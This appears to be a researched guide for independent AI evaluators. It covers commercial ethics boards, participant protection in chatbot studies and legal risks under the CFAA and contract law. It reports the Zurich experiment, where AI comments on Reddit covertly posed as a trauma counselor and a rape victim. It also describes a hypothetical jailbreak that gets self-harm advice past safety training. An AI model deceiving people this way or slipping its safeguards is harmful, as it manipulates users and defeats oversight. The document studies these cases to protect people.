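Researchers and sponsors pay commercial boards to review their studies, while the participants the boards protect mostly do not know they exist. A researcher who finds one board too strict can take the next study to another, so critics worry that boards compete by being quick and lenient. Congress investigated this in the late 2000s. BioWorld reported that Representative Bart Stupak said his committee wanted to know whether researchers were "IRB shopping", meaning choosing boards for fast and cheap approval.

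The best-known evidence comes from an undercover test that GAO ran for that committee. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical license, and a device for use inside women's bodies after surgery. They sent the study plan to three commercial boards. One asked for a consent form at a fifth-grade reading level, then approved the study 7–0, saying the device was "probably very safe". The board had accepted a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device, though a search of the FDA's public database would have exposed the lie.

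The other two boards asked for so much more information that the investigators gave up. A member of one called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) identifies the board that approved the study as Coast IRB in Colorado, which agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated research and then shut down.

The test shows that a bad board could stay in business, but not that payment made it bad. All three boards charged for reviews, and two did their job, although none questioned the forged license. GAO picked boards with light initial paperwork, so they were not typical, and it tested no university boards for comparison.

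In a second part of the test, GAO advertised a fake IRB that promised "Fast Approval!". A real company sent it a study involving invasive surgery, and five others inquired. This is arguably stronger evidence for the critics, since it suggests that at least some customers care about speed and do not check who is reviewing their work.

The industry has since become much more concentrated. WCG formed from a merger in 2012 and bought four more boards, and Advarra formed the same way in 2017 and bought three. GAO found that by 2021 the two reviewed about 92% of the drug research that went to commercial boards. Private equity firms owned both companies. Commercial boards' share of all drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, although the pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure by slowing research at universities. These numbers cover only drug trials, so they are weak evidence of who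 reviews behavioral studies.

Most of the 11 experts GAO consulted worried that a focus on profit or speed may have made investor-owned boards less attentive to harm. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the journalist Sue Coons that she worries these boards may do only what the rules require, though she does not suspect them of breaking the rules. That could easily matter in AI research, where a study of scraped posts or old chat logs can be exempt and still treat people badly.

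Stephen Rosenfeld, who once ran one of the boards that became WCG, told Coons that commercial boards used to keep their members strictly apart from the business because people doubted that anyone could do ethics review for profit. He thinks concern about this separation has faded as the companies have grown. Rosenfeld is also a founder of North Star, so he has an interest in the nonprofit alternative.

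### The boards' reply

The companies reply that their fees do not depend on the outcome, and WCG IRB's *Fees* states that the company charges the same amount whatever the board decides and bills only after the review. This removes the most obvious incentive to approve a particular study, but not the hope of future business. A drug company with dozens of trials offers much more valuable future business than a freelancer with one, so a board has little to lose by turning down Part B.

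The commercial boards that GAO interviewed said they also have internal safeguards, which keep sales staff off the board, bar members from owning shares in the company, and limit what investors can see. Federal rules require none of these. The rules bar members from reviewing studies in which they have a conflicting interest, but do not require boards to manage the conflicts of the organization that runs them.

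University boards have conflicts of interest too, because universities depend on research money. GAO cites a 2015 survey of IRB members at academic institutions, in which 25% of those who reported a conflict had voted on a study it affected. The Institute for Progress argues that outside boards face less of this financial pressure. Its example is Jesse Gelsinger, who died in a 1999 gene therapy trial run by a university with financial ties to a company that stood to profit. But this advantage matters less to an unaffiliated researcher, who has no employer to pressure the board.

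The think tank also argues that competition improves review. It mainly proposes letting academics with federal grants choose any compliant board, so that slow or arbitrary boards lose work. It cites a review of 52 studies, which found that boards differed widely in how they judged research, even when they received identical plans. It adds that a board that sees hundreds of similar studies learns what tends to go wrong.

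Competition probably makes review faster. Two commercial boards told GAO that final approval took about three weeks, compared with about 18 weeks at two boards run by institutions, though four boards are too few to generalize from. It is less clear that competition makes review better. A researcher can easily compare prices and waiting times but cannot see how well a board protects participants, so she is unlikely to choose a board on that basis. The inconsistency in the 52 studies also supports the critics, because shopping for a lenient board only works if boards disagree.

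### What nobody has measured

Nobody knows whether commercial, nonprofit or university boards protect people best. GAO found in 2023 that neither of the two main federal overseers had assessed how well IRBs protect participants, partly because no validated measure exists. Inspectors check whether boards follow the regulations. Inspections are rare: the FDA inspected an average of 133 of the country's roughly 2,300 active boards a year, and the Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees federally funded health research, aimed for three or four routine inspections.

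The available signs of a review board's quality are weak. Government registration is almost no evidence of quality, since GAO registered its fictitious board in 2009. Accreditation is more demanding and covers an organization's whole system for protecting participants, but Fernandez Lynch and Rosenfeld doubt that it reflects the ethical quality of decisions. A high approval rate is ambiguous, because a board's staff may have fixed the problems before the members voted.

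An unaffiliated researcher can still get some idea of how seriously a board is reviewing her study by asking for the reasons behind its decision. The board is probably reviewing Part B seriously if it asks what she will do if a participant mentions suicide, but it may not be if it only corrects the consent form.

### Experience with AI studies

The boards that welcome unaffiliated researchers mostly advertise experience in fields other than AI. The New York Academy of Medicine lists experts in epidemiology, nursing research and public health law, and North Star Review Board has reviewed many social and behavioral studies. That experience may be more useful for Part B than technical knowledge of AI, because the main risk is to people's mood. Part C uses private chat logs, so it needs a board that understands how easily someone could re-identify the people in them.

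*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Ethical Review by IRBs*, an article by the commercial board WCG, discusses which AI projects could be exempt and what counts as private data, and notes that IRBs have no federal regulations specific to AI. The article does not prove that WCG has experience reviewing AI studies. Some universities have gone further for their own researchers. For example, Northeastern University's *Fall 2025 IRB Newsletter* (2025) announced a separate form for studies that use AI systems.

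Eto, Miller, Lifson and colleagues (2026) argue that traditional IRBs are struggling to keep pace with AI, and propose matching the review to a project's maturity and its possible effect on people. Their proposal is for health care, where a hospital usually develops or buys the system. An outside evaluator doesn't control the product and often knows little about how it works, so she could not answer some questions that a hospital could.

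Before paying, she should ask whether the board has reviewed a study in which participants talked freely with a chatbot. A board that hasn't can still invite an outside expert to advise its members, as Huang would at Emory.

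## How are people in AI evaluations protected from harm?

An AI evaluation can harm four groups of people: recruited participants, people studied without their knowledge, people who appear in chat logs, and testers who read the system's output. Ethics boards have the most practice at protecting recruited participants. They pay less attention to the other groups, and a tester who works alone may get no protection.

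### Recruited participants

A chatbot can upset a participant, give her bad advice or leave her believing something false. Her private messages can also leak. The basic safeguard is informed consent, which means the researcher explains the study and its risks beforehand and the participant freely agrees. A consent form for a chatbot study should warn that some replies may be false or distressing, and that the company behind the chatbot will receive whatever participants type. It should also not promise too much privacy. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the US health department, wanted researchers to disclose that participants may be identifiable even after their names are removed.

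Consent covers less in a chatbot study than in a survey, because researchers cannot show people in advance what the chatbot will write. Researchers therefore need rules, written before the study starts, for when to end a session or the whole study. Someone also has to notice when a rule applies, which is hard in a large study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* and gave some of them a chatbot that quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. That group had 92,308 sessions in about eight weeks, too many for anyone to read live. The platform sent instant alerts about unsafe exchanges.

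Participants should also get fair pay. According to the checklist in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), under the NeurIPS code of ethics researchers should pay people who collect or label data at least the local minimum wage. The terms of payment can matter as much as the amount, because participants who are paid only if they finish have a reason to continue even when they are upset.

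McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, points out that some companies ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements, and that a participant who does not understand the legal language may be afraid to report harm. Independent evaluators usually have no trade secrets to protect, so they can leave such agreements out.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Some AI evaluations involve physical danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a virus. The team, based mainly at the research organization Active Site in Massachusetts, recruited 153 adults with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic,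 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) turned off.

Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI. Far fewer people finished than the team had expected, so a real difference between the groups would have been hard to detect.

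The commercial board Advarra approved the protocol and all amendments, which is some evidence that a board open to outside researchers can handle a demanding AI study. Participants gave written consent, completed safety training online and in person, and received hourly pay. They could leave without losing pay for the time they had worked. A bonus for completing the study may have encouraged some to stay longer than they wanted, but 25 people dropped out or missed too many sessions.

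The team reduced the physical danger mostly by choosing harmless materials. Participants grew human cells that had tested negative for human pathogens, used a strain of *E. coli* that does not cause disease, and produced a virus that does not make people ill. The tasks were also biologically separate, so nobody carried out the whole process. Participants worked in a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous material, and the project had its own biosafety committee.

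### Deception and debriefing

Researchers sometimes mislead participants because people behave differently when they know what a study is testing. This is easier to justify if participants agree beforehand that they will not learn everything until the end. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, for example, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran persuasion experiments with 6,923 people. Participants consented to take part but did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A committee at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute's Research Assurance Board both approved the work.

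The researcher must then debrief participants, explaining what she concealed and why, and correcting anything false. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) told participants after a quiz whether a human or an AI had been trying to persuade them, and gave them the correct answers.

Debriefing can undo at least some of the harm. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued for or against it. The consent form warned participants that they might see inaccurate information. Models that argued for the theory substantially increased belief in it, but a correction afterwards reversed the effect.

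Without a correction, a chatbot's effect on people's opinions can last. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot praise social media to some participants, and roughly 60% of the effect on their opinions remained three weeks later. A debriefing is much less useful if the harm is distress, because an explanation does not undo the humiliation a participant has already felt.

Some researchers obtain consent and debrief participants without oversight from an ethics board. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports a study that recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. According to the paper, the study fell outside ethics review because it used only questionnaires "without any intervention on human participants". That description is doubtful for a persuasion study, at least under the US definition of intervention.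 Still, participants gave consent twice and received a full debriefing, which is more than some studies with ethics review have offered.

### People who do not know about the study

People who do not know that a study exists cannot refuse to take part or withdraw. The best-known example in AI research is an experiment by University of Zurich researchers, which became public in April 2025. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers did not reveal that an AI had written the comments.

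A separate AI model read users' old posts and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the comments could appeal to them. The model's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit later allowed the moderators to release. The AI claimed an identity or experience of its own in 43% of them. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the characters the AI played.

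Ho (2025) reported in the *Washington Post* that the university's ethics committee for arts and social sciences had reviewed the wider project, which comprised the Reddit experiment and three other studies, in 2024. The committee called the experiment "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But its advice was not legally binding, and the researchers did not tell the forum's users or moderators. They also broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments.

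The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify the violation. They told the moderators on March 17, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum's members on April 26.

The moderators also complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university at first declined to oppose publication, describing the risks as "minimal", which is hard to reconcile with its own committee's advice. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

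### Was the Zurich experiment avoidable?

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, sets out conditions for research without consent in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risk should be no greater than people face in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be valuable enough to justify the study. Researchers should tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. They also need permission from whoever looks after the community, as they would from a school before studying its pupils.

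Hurst thinks the false trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, though she concedes that a committee might not have foreseen it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst ethics violations she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people may stop debating on the forum if they cannot trust that they are arguing with a person. The anger is good evidence that members felt wronged, but weaker evidence of how many people an individual comment distressed.

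The researchers had some reason to want a natural setting, since a survey can give a very misleading picture of what AI does elsewhere. Velez and colleagues found that one openly persuasive conversation in a survey moved support for a basic income by about 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion in ordinary use moved it by about 1 point. But Velez and colleagues studied ordinary use by building their own platform and recruiting people to it, and Hackenburg and colleagues concealed the AI from people who had consented.

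Neither design reproduces a public forum, but the researchers could have asked the forum's moderators for permission. One moderator told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help scientists who approached them first. The moderators might well have refused, but that was not a good reason to avoid asking them.

### People who appear in chat logs

People tell chatbots about their families, colleagues and former partners. If a user donates her chat history to a study, she may reveal her sister's medical history or her boss's affair. The likely harm to them is exposure, and the user's consent does not cover it because the information is not only hers.

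The main safeguard is data minimization, which means collecting only what the study needs and deleting the rest early. A researcher who wants to know how often a chatbot encourages people to cut off friends does not need the friends' names. She can ask people donating chat logs to replace names before sending them, label each conversation herself, and then delete the text. She should also avoid pasting the logs into another company's AI model, since that would share private information with that company too. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) warned that AI can infer facts that people never disclosed, so removing names may not protect someone with an unusual job or illness.

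Research on public posts can also upset people. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes researchers who had reported ethics approval but retracted their paper after complaints from the community they had studied. It also cites a 2021 study, which found that only 13.9% of the Reddit-based studies it examined mentioned an ethics board or a related term. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends the right to study technology, lists guides for such work, including the Association of Internet Researchers' *Internet Research: Ethical Guidelines 3.0*. Researchers without an ethics board can use these guides.

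### Testers who read disturbing output

Red teamers may spend days reading descriptions of abuse, suicide or violence that they have asked a system to write. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares them with content moderators, who remove disturbing posts from social media. Some moderators have suffered serious psychological harm. The comparison is reasonable, but it is not direct evidence of how often red teamers are harmed. Red teamers' work may be harder in one respect, because they also have to write the prompts and may spend hours imagining how an abuser or a suicidal child would talk.

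Moderators often protect themselves by turning the sound down or off, which someone testing a voice chatbot cannot do. The paper suggests that organizations hire someone to look after testers' mental health, and that testers support one another and talk openly about the effects. A freelancer has no employer to arrange this, but she can work in short batches, read text instead of listening where possible, and agree with another tester to check in on each other. Some output from image generators may also be illegal to possess.

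Paid raters need similar care, but research rules may not cover them. McKee notes that the Association for Computational Linguistics distinguishes people who label data from research subjects, while other researchers argue that labeling is a form of participation. Researchers can warn raters about what they will read and let them skip items without losing pay, even while this question is unsettled.

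### How often do researchers report safeguards?

McKee used an AI model to check every paper from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS (2021 and 2022) and AAAI (2021 to 2023). Roughly 9% had collected new data from people. The table shows how many of those papers reported each safeguard.

| Safeguard reported | AAAI, 2021–2023 | NeurIPS, 2021–2022 | Both, weighted average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ethics review | 9.9% | 53.6% | 25.8% |
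| Consent | 2.6% | 43.8% | 17.5% |
| Pay | 19.5% | 33.6% | 24.6% |

NeurIPS may have done better partly because its checklist asked authors about ethics review. McKee calls the count exploratory, and the model may have misread some papers. The figures are also too old to describe current practice.

In a newer count from a neighboring field, *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!*, Besançon and Isenberg (2026) checked 255 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of a data visualization conference. Of the 189 papers that involved participants, 26 (13.8%) reported both ethics approval and consent, and only six of those also gave an approval number. Besançon and Isenberg stress that researchers who do not report approval may still have it. Publishers and institutions had investigated some of their own papers for missing statements and eventually cleared them, but reconstructing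 the old rules took a long time.

A checklist does not guarantee that researchers have thought carefully about their answers. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), a paper on AI agents for drug discovery, includes the NeurIPS checklist and answers "No" to the question about ethics approval, explaining that the participants were experts who rated proposed molecules, so the study "carries no risk". This is probably close to the truth, but the researchers are judging their own work. An unaffiliated evaluator should keep her approval or exemption letter and quote its number, or state why she did not need one.

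### Harms that boards may not weigh

Even a careful board might not consider whether a study's findings could be dangerous. Section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule instructs boards weighing a study's risks and benefits not to count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks, and gives effects on public policy as an example.

There is a good case for this rule. Without it, a board could block a study of welfare payments because its members disliked the policy the results might support. Boards also have no special ability to predict how others will use a finding years later.

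The rule works badly for studies of dangerous capabilities, where the main hazard may be the knowledge they produce. Suppose a researcher asks 30 volunteers to try to plan a poisoning with a chatbot's help. The volunteers face little risk, so a board could easily approve the study. But publishing the prompts that worked might help a real poisoner, and the board is not supposed to consider that risk.

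SACHRP objected that the rule lets boards count benefits to society but not harms to it. It also expected most boards to ignore harms to groups, such as when findings reinforce prejudice. Boards can also easily miss harm to bystanders, because the rule refers only to risks to subjects.

The rule does not bind a board that reviews a privately funded study outside the Common Rule. Such a board could go further, although many boards apply the federal criteria to every study they review. Changing the rule would also not help much with most tests of dangerous capabilities, which involve no human subjects and so usually never reach a board.

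### What could fill the gap?

Hong and colleagues arranged a second review, in which an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the virus trial and authorized publication. Two funders each had a representative on the board, and one of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' association. This is a weakness, because developers have an interest in what the public learns about their models. A researcher with less money could ask two or three independent specialists to read the draft before publication.

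The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, offers principles for this kind of judgment. It adapts the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement on which US research ethics is based, to research on computers and networks. Belmont's three principles are respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and doing good) and justice. The Menlo Report adds respect for law and public interest, and asks researchers to consider everyone their work might affect, not only its subjects. In the poisoning study, this would include potential victims. Following the report is voluntary, and a researcher who applies it alone is still judging her own work.

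Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review uses a panel to assess the risks that research projects pose to society. Researchers who apply for certain internal grants must describe these risks and how they will reduce them, and they receive the money only after the panel finishes its review. In its first year, which Bernstein and colleagues described in 2021, the panel reviewed 41 proposals and often raised concerns about dual use, meaning that someone could use the work to cause harm. 58% of the researchers surveyed felt that the process had influenced their design, which is encouraging but does not show that it prevented harm. Because the panel's power comes from the grant, the model does not transfer easily to researchers who fund their own work.

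Several groups have written questions about AI for ordinary review boards to use. Eto's *AI HSR Risk Reference Tool* covers four risks: wrong classifications, models that nobody can explain, unequal performance across groups, and loss of privacy. The website reports tests at more than 23 institutions and a 21% improvement in reviewers' confidence, but greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. The tool is meant for research that develops AI, and it leaves psychological harm and deception to the normal review, although these are often the main risks when outsiders test a chatbot.

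*Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence* (Makridis, Boese and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of extra review questions at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers report that the questions sped up reviews and made projects easier to assess, including for reviewers with no AI expertise. Their main concern is medical AI that works worse for some patients than others. Such checklists can help a board understand the technology, but they do not allow it to weigh long-range effects where the Common Rule applies.

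An unaffiliated evaluator's most practical option is probably to use the Menlo Report to list who could be harmed, then show the list and the draft to people with no stake in the result. She can often publish the rate and type of failure while withholding the exact prompts.

### Protecting people in Part B

In Part B of the example study, the researcher does not need to deceive her 200 participants. She can tell them that she is studying how conversations with a companion chatbot affect mood, without adding that she expects some of them to feel worse. The consent form should say that the chatbot is not a therapist, that its replies may be upsetting or wrong, and that its developer will receive the messages.

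She should begin with about 20 people who are not in distress, and invite lonelier participants only if those sessions go well. She could run a few sessions at a time so that she or an assistant can watch every conversation. She would end a session if the participant mentioned suicide or the chatbot encouraged self-harm, and a clinician would be available to call the participant that day. She also needs a rule for the whole study, such as pausing it if three of the first 20 people report a large drop in mood.

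Every participant should get the full $10, including people who leave after two minutes. If the session and questionnaires take half an hour, this comes to $20 an hour, well above the federal minimum wage. In the debriefing, the researcher should correct any bad advice the chatbot gave and provide the number of a crisis line. She should also send a message the next day, because some people may not feel worse until later.

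Sending that message requires a way to contact participants, which conflicts with keeping as little data as possible. A recruitment site that passes on messages without revealing names would solve most of the problem. But the clinician may need a phone number in an emergency, so the researcher could keep the numbers in a separate file and delete them after a week.

### Protecting people in Part C

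For Part C, 40 users donate old chat logs that mention their friends and relatives. Asking those friends and relatives for consent could itself cause harm. For example, a husband might learn from the request that his wife has been discussing their marriage with a chatbot. It is safer for the researcher never to find out who the people mentioned in the logs are.

She could give donors a simple program that runs on their own computers and replaces names, places and employers with labels such as "friend 1". Donors would then read the result and remove anything they would not want the other person to know they had shared. Such programs miss some identifying details, so she should check each log when it arrives and delete any that remain. She should publish totals and invented examples instead of real quotations, since a friend might recognize even a short passage.

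Some logs may reveal that a person is in danger, such as a child being abused by a relative. The researcher should decide with her board beforehand what she would report and to whom, and tell donors before they send anything. She may be unable to help that child once names are removed from the logs, so the program should also warn donors about this and show them where to report abuse themselves.

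## Can an evaluator be sued or prosecuted?

A company can sue an independent evaluator in the United States, and a prosecutor could in theory charge one. There seems to be no public example of either happening to someone who only typed prompts into a public chatbot in good faith. Breach of contract is a much stronger basis for a case than hacking laws, because the developer invited the public to use the chatbot, but an evaluator who makes it misbehave has often broken a rule she accepted when she opened her account.

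### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). It forbids people to obtain information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization or by exceeding their authorized access, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. Nearly every computer on the internet counts as protected. A first offense is usually a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in prison, but it can be a felony if, for example, the person acted for financial gain.

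A company can also sue under the act, usually only if the offense cost it at least $5,000 within a year. Generating a few hundred chatbot replies costs far less than that, so the company would have to rely on other expenses, such as paying staff to investigate.

Researchers long feared that breaking a website's terms might by itself make their access unauthorized. Prosecutors used this theory against Lori Drew in 2008. She had helped create a MySpace profile for an invented 16-year-old boy, which she and others used to deceive a 13-year-old girl, who later killed herself. A jury convicted Drew of misdemeanors because the false profile broke MySpace's terms, but the judge overturned the verdict in 2009. He thought a law making every such breach a crime would be too vague to be constitutional.

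Sandvig v. Barr (2020) involved research much closer to AI evaluation. Computer scientists planned to post fictitious job seekers and vacancies on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms forbade false information, so the researchers asked a federal court to confirm that they would not be committing a crime. The judge ruled that merely breaking a public website's terms does not violate the CFAA. The ruling favors evaluators who pose as invented users, such as a teenager, but a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

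The Supreme Court narrowed the law in Van Buren v. United States (2021). A Georgia police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held, 6–3, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. A person does that only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as files or folders, and his purpose does not matter. The Court compared this to a gate that is either up or down. It did not decide whether a written policy can put part of a computer off limits, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

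An evaluator with a paid account is allowed to access the chatbot. Suppose she uses a jailbreak prompt, written to get around the model's safety training, and the chatbot gives her advice on self-harm. The company could argue that its safety filter denied her access to that advice. This argument seems weak, because the model generated the advice when she asked rather than retrieving it from a restricted folder. The argument would be much stronger if her prompt made the system reveal another customer's conversation.

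hiQ v. LinkedIn concerned a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn had told it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the CFAA probably does not apply to pages that anyone can view without a password. An evaluator can rely on this only for tests that she runs without logging in, and companion chatbots usually require an account.

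### New accounts after a ban

An evaluator's legal position gets worse once a company has told her to stop using its service. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit considered a service that collected people's social media accounts in one place, using Facebook logins they had willingly shared. Jones Day explains that the court still let Facebook revoke the service's access, and treated continued access after a cease-and-desist letter as unauthorized. The court also said that breaking a website's terms does not by itself make access unauthorized.

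An evaluator who receives such a letter and then opens a new account under another name therefore takes a much bigger risk than she took with her original prompts. It is less clear whether an automatic suspension email has the same effect as a lawyer's letter, since the email may close only one account and leave her free to return. It is safer for her to assume that it might, and to ask the company before she returns.

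A newer case concerned who accesses a website when an AI agent acts for a user. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an AI agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for them. A trial court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's website. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted that order, holding that it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). No earlier decision had settled the question, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

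This does little for an evaluator who types her own prompts, because she is the user, but it could help people who build testing tools. If a nonprofit gave volunteers a program that sent test prompts from their own accounts, the nonprofit could argue that only the volunteers had accessed the chatbot. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, stresses that Perplexity's users operate the tool themselves. The argument would be weaker if the nonprofit ran the program remotely. The court also decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, based on the facts it had at an early stage of the case.

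### The Justice Department's policy on prosecutions

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice instructed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. To qualify, researchers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith, in a way designed to avoid harming anyone. They must also use what they learn primarily to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer or more secure. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it is not acting in good faith.

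A test for bias probably falls outside this definition. A chatbot that suggests lower salaries to women than to men has a serious flaw, but it is hardly a security flaw. It is also doubtful that harmful advice to a distressed teenager would count as one. The policy mentions safety only in describing how researchers must use their results, which does not widen the kinds of flaw it covers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which wants stronger protection for AI researchers, also thinks existing protections may not cover tests for discrimination, inaccuracy or toxic output.

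Another part of the policy may be more useful to these testers. Under it, some breaches of a website's terms are not enough to justify charges, such as creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. The researchers in Sandvig planned to do almost exactly that. Posing as an invented teenager on a chatbot service looks similar, and the reasoning does not depend on whether the tester is looking for a security flaw.

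The policy is an internal instruction, so the department can change it, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. It does not bind companies, which can still sue under the CFAA, or state prosecutors, who enforce state law.

### State computer-crime laws

Every state has its own computer-crime law, and the Supreme Court's reading of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) does not control how state courts read theirs. California's law is the most important for AI evaluators because so many developers are based there. Amazon sued Perplexity under both that law and the CFAA, and Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) report that the Ninth Circuit thought both claims were likely to fail.

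California's law is still broader than the federal one in some ways. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit held that a person with a valid password can violate the California law by knowingly taking or using data without permission. A company can sue under it without the $5,000 loss that the federal law usually requires, and may recover its legal fees. So a company that disliked an evaluation could allege that the evaluator had permission to chat with its model but not to collect the replies for a critical report. That seems far from what legislators meant by computer crime, but the evaluator would still have to pay a lawyer to make that argument.

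A Missouri case shows how a state investigation can burden someone who has done nothing wrong. In 2021 a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* noticed that a state website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers in the code behind its pages, which any browser can display. He told the state and waited for a fix before publishing. The governor called him a hacker and asked for him to be prosecuted. The county prosecutor took about four months to decide not to charge him.

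### Breach of contract

To win a contract claim, a company must show that the evaluator accepted its terms and broke them, and usually that the breach caused it a loss. Good intentions are generally no defense. Only the company, not a prosecutor, can bring the case. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* suggests that after the Perplexity ruling, companies may rely more on terms of service to control AI agents. They could also use those terms to control evaluators.

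hiQ won its main argument about hacking against LinkedIn, but in November 2022 a trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through workers who used fake accounts. hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment against it. Because hiQ sold what it collected, an evaluator who published her results free of charge would have a more sympathetic case, but using fake accounts would still be a breach.

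The most relevant contract case for nonprofits is X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate. The center, which later tested a chatbot by posing as a 13-year-old, had published reports criticizing how the social network X handled hate speech and misinformation. X sued in 2023 for breach of contract and violation of the CFAA, among other claims, as Nayar describes in a post for EFF. X objected that the center had scraped posts, or collected them automatically, in violation of its terms.

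X wanted compensation for advertisers who left after the reports appeared. At a hearing, Judge Charles Breyer told X's lawyer that X could not recover lost advertising revenue unless the center could have foreseen that loss when it accepted the terms, according to MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*. Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. The CFAA claim failed because X had not described a loss from technological harm, such as damaged data or an interrupted service.

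Breyer dismissed the state-law claims under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants quickly end lawsuits that target speech on matters of public interest. "This case is about punishing the defendants for their speech," he wrote, according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, arguing that its claims concern "unlawful access to and scraping of X's data" and that the center is an activist group that set out to damage its business, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. The center replied that the case was about its reports, whatever X called its claims.

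Breyer's ruling is encouraging for evaluators, but it depended on what X asked for. A company that sought only a small sum and an order barring the evaluator from its service would have a better case, because it would not need to blame the published findings for its losses. It might not think the case worth the bad publicity, however. An evaluator outside California may also lack the protection of a strong anti-SLAPP law. Most states have anti-SLAPP laws, but they vary in strength, and federal courts in Texas do not apply the Texas law.

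### Defamation and other claims about the findings

A company that sues for defamation must generally prove that the evaluator published a false statement of fact, that the statement damaged the company's reputation, and that the evaluator was at fault. A court would probably treat a major AI developer as a public figure, so the developer would also have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the evaluator knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored signs that it was. An honest mistake in counting a chatbot's replies would not meet that test. Calling the chatbot "unsafe for children" is probably an opinion rather than a statement of fact if the evaluator also publishes the facts behind it.

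Evaluators face the most legal risk when their method makes a rare failure look common. In 2023 Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, reported that X had shown major companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. X sued, alleging that the group had followed only extremist accounts and big brands, then refreshed the page until the advertisements it wanted appeared. A chatbot developer could make the same complaint about a tester who tried 200 prompts and published the worst three replies. The tester can largely avoid that complaint by reporting how many prompts she sent, how often each kind failed, and which version she tested, and she should keep the full transcripts.

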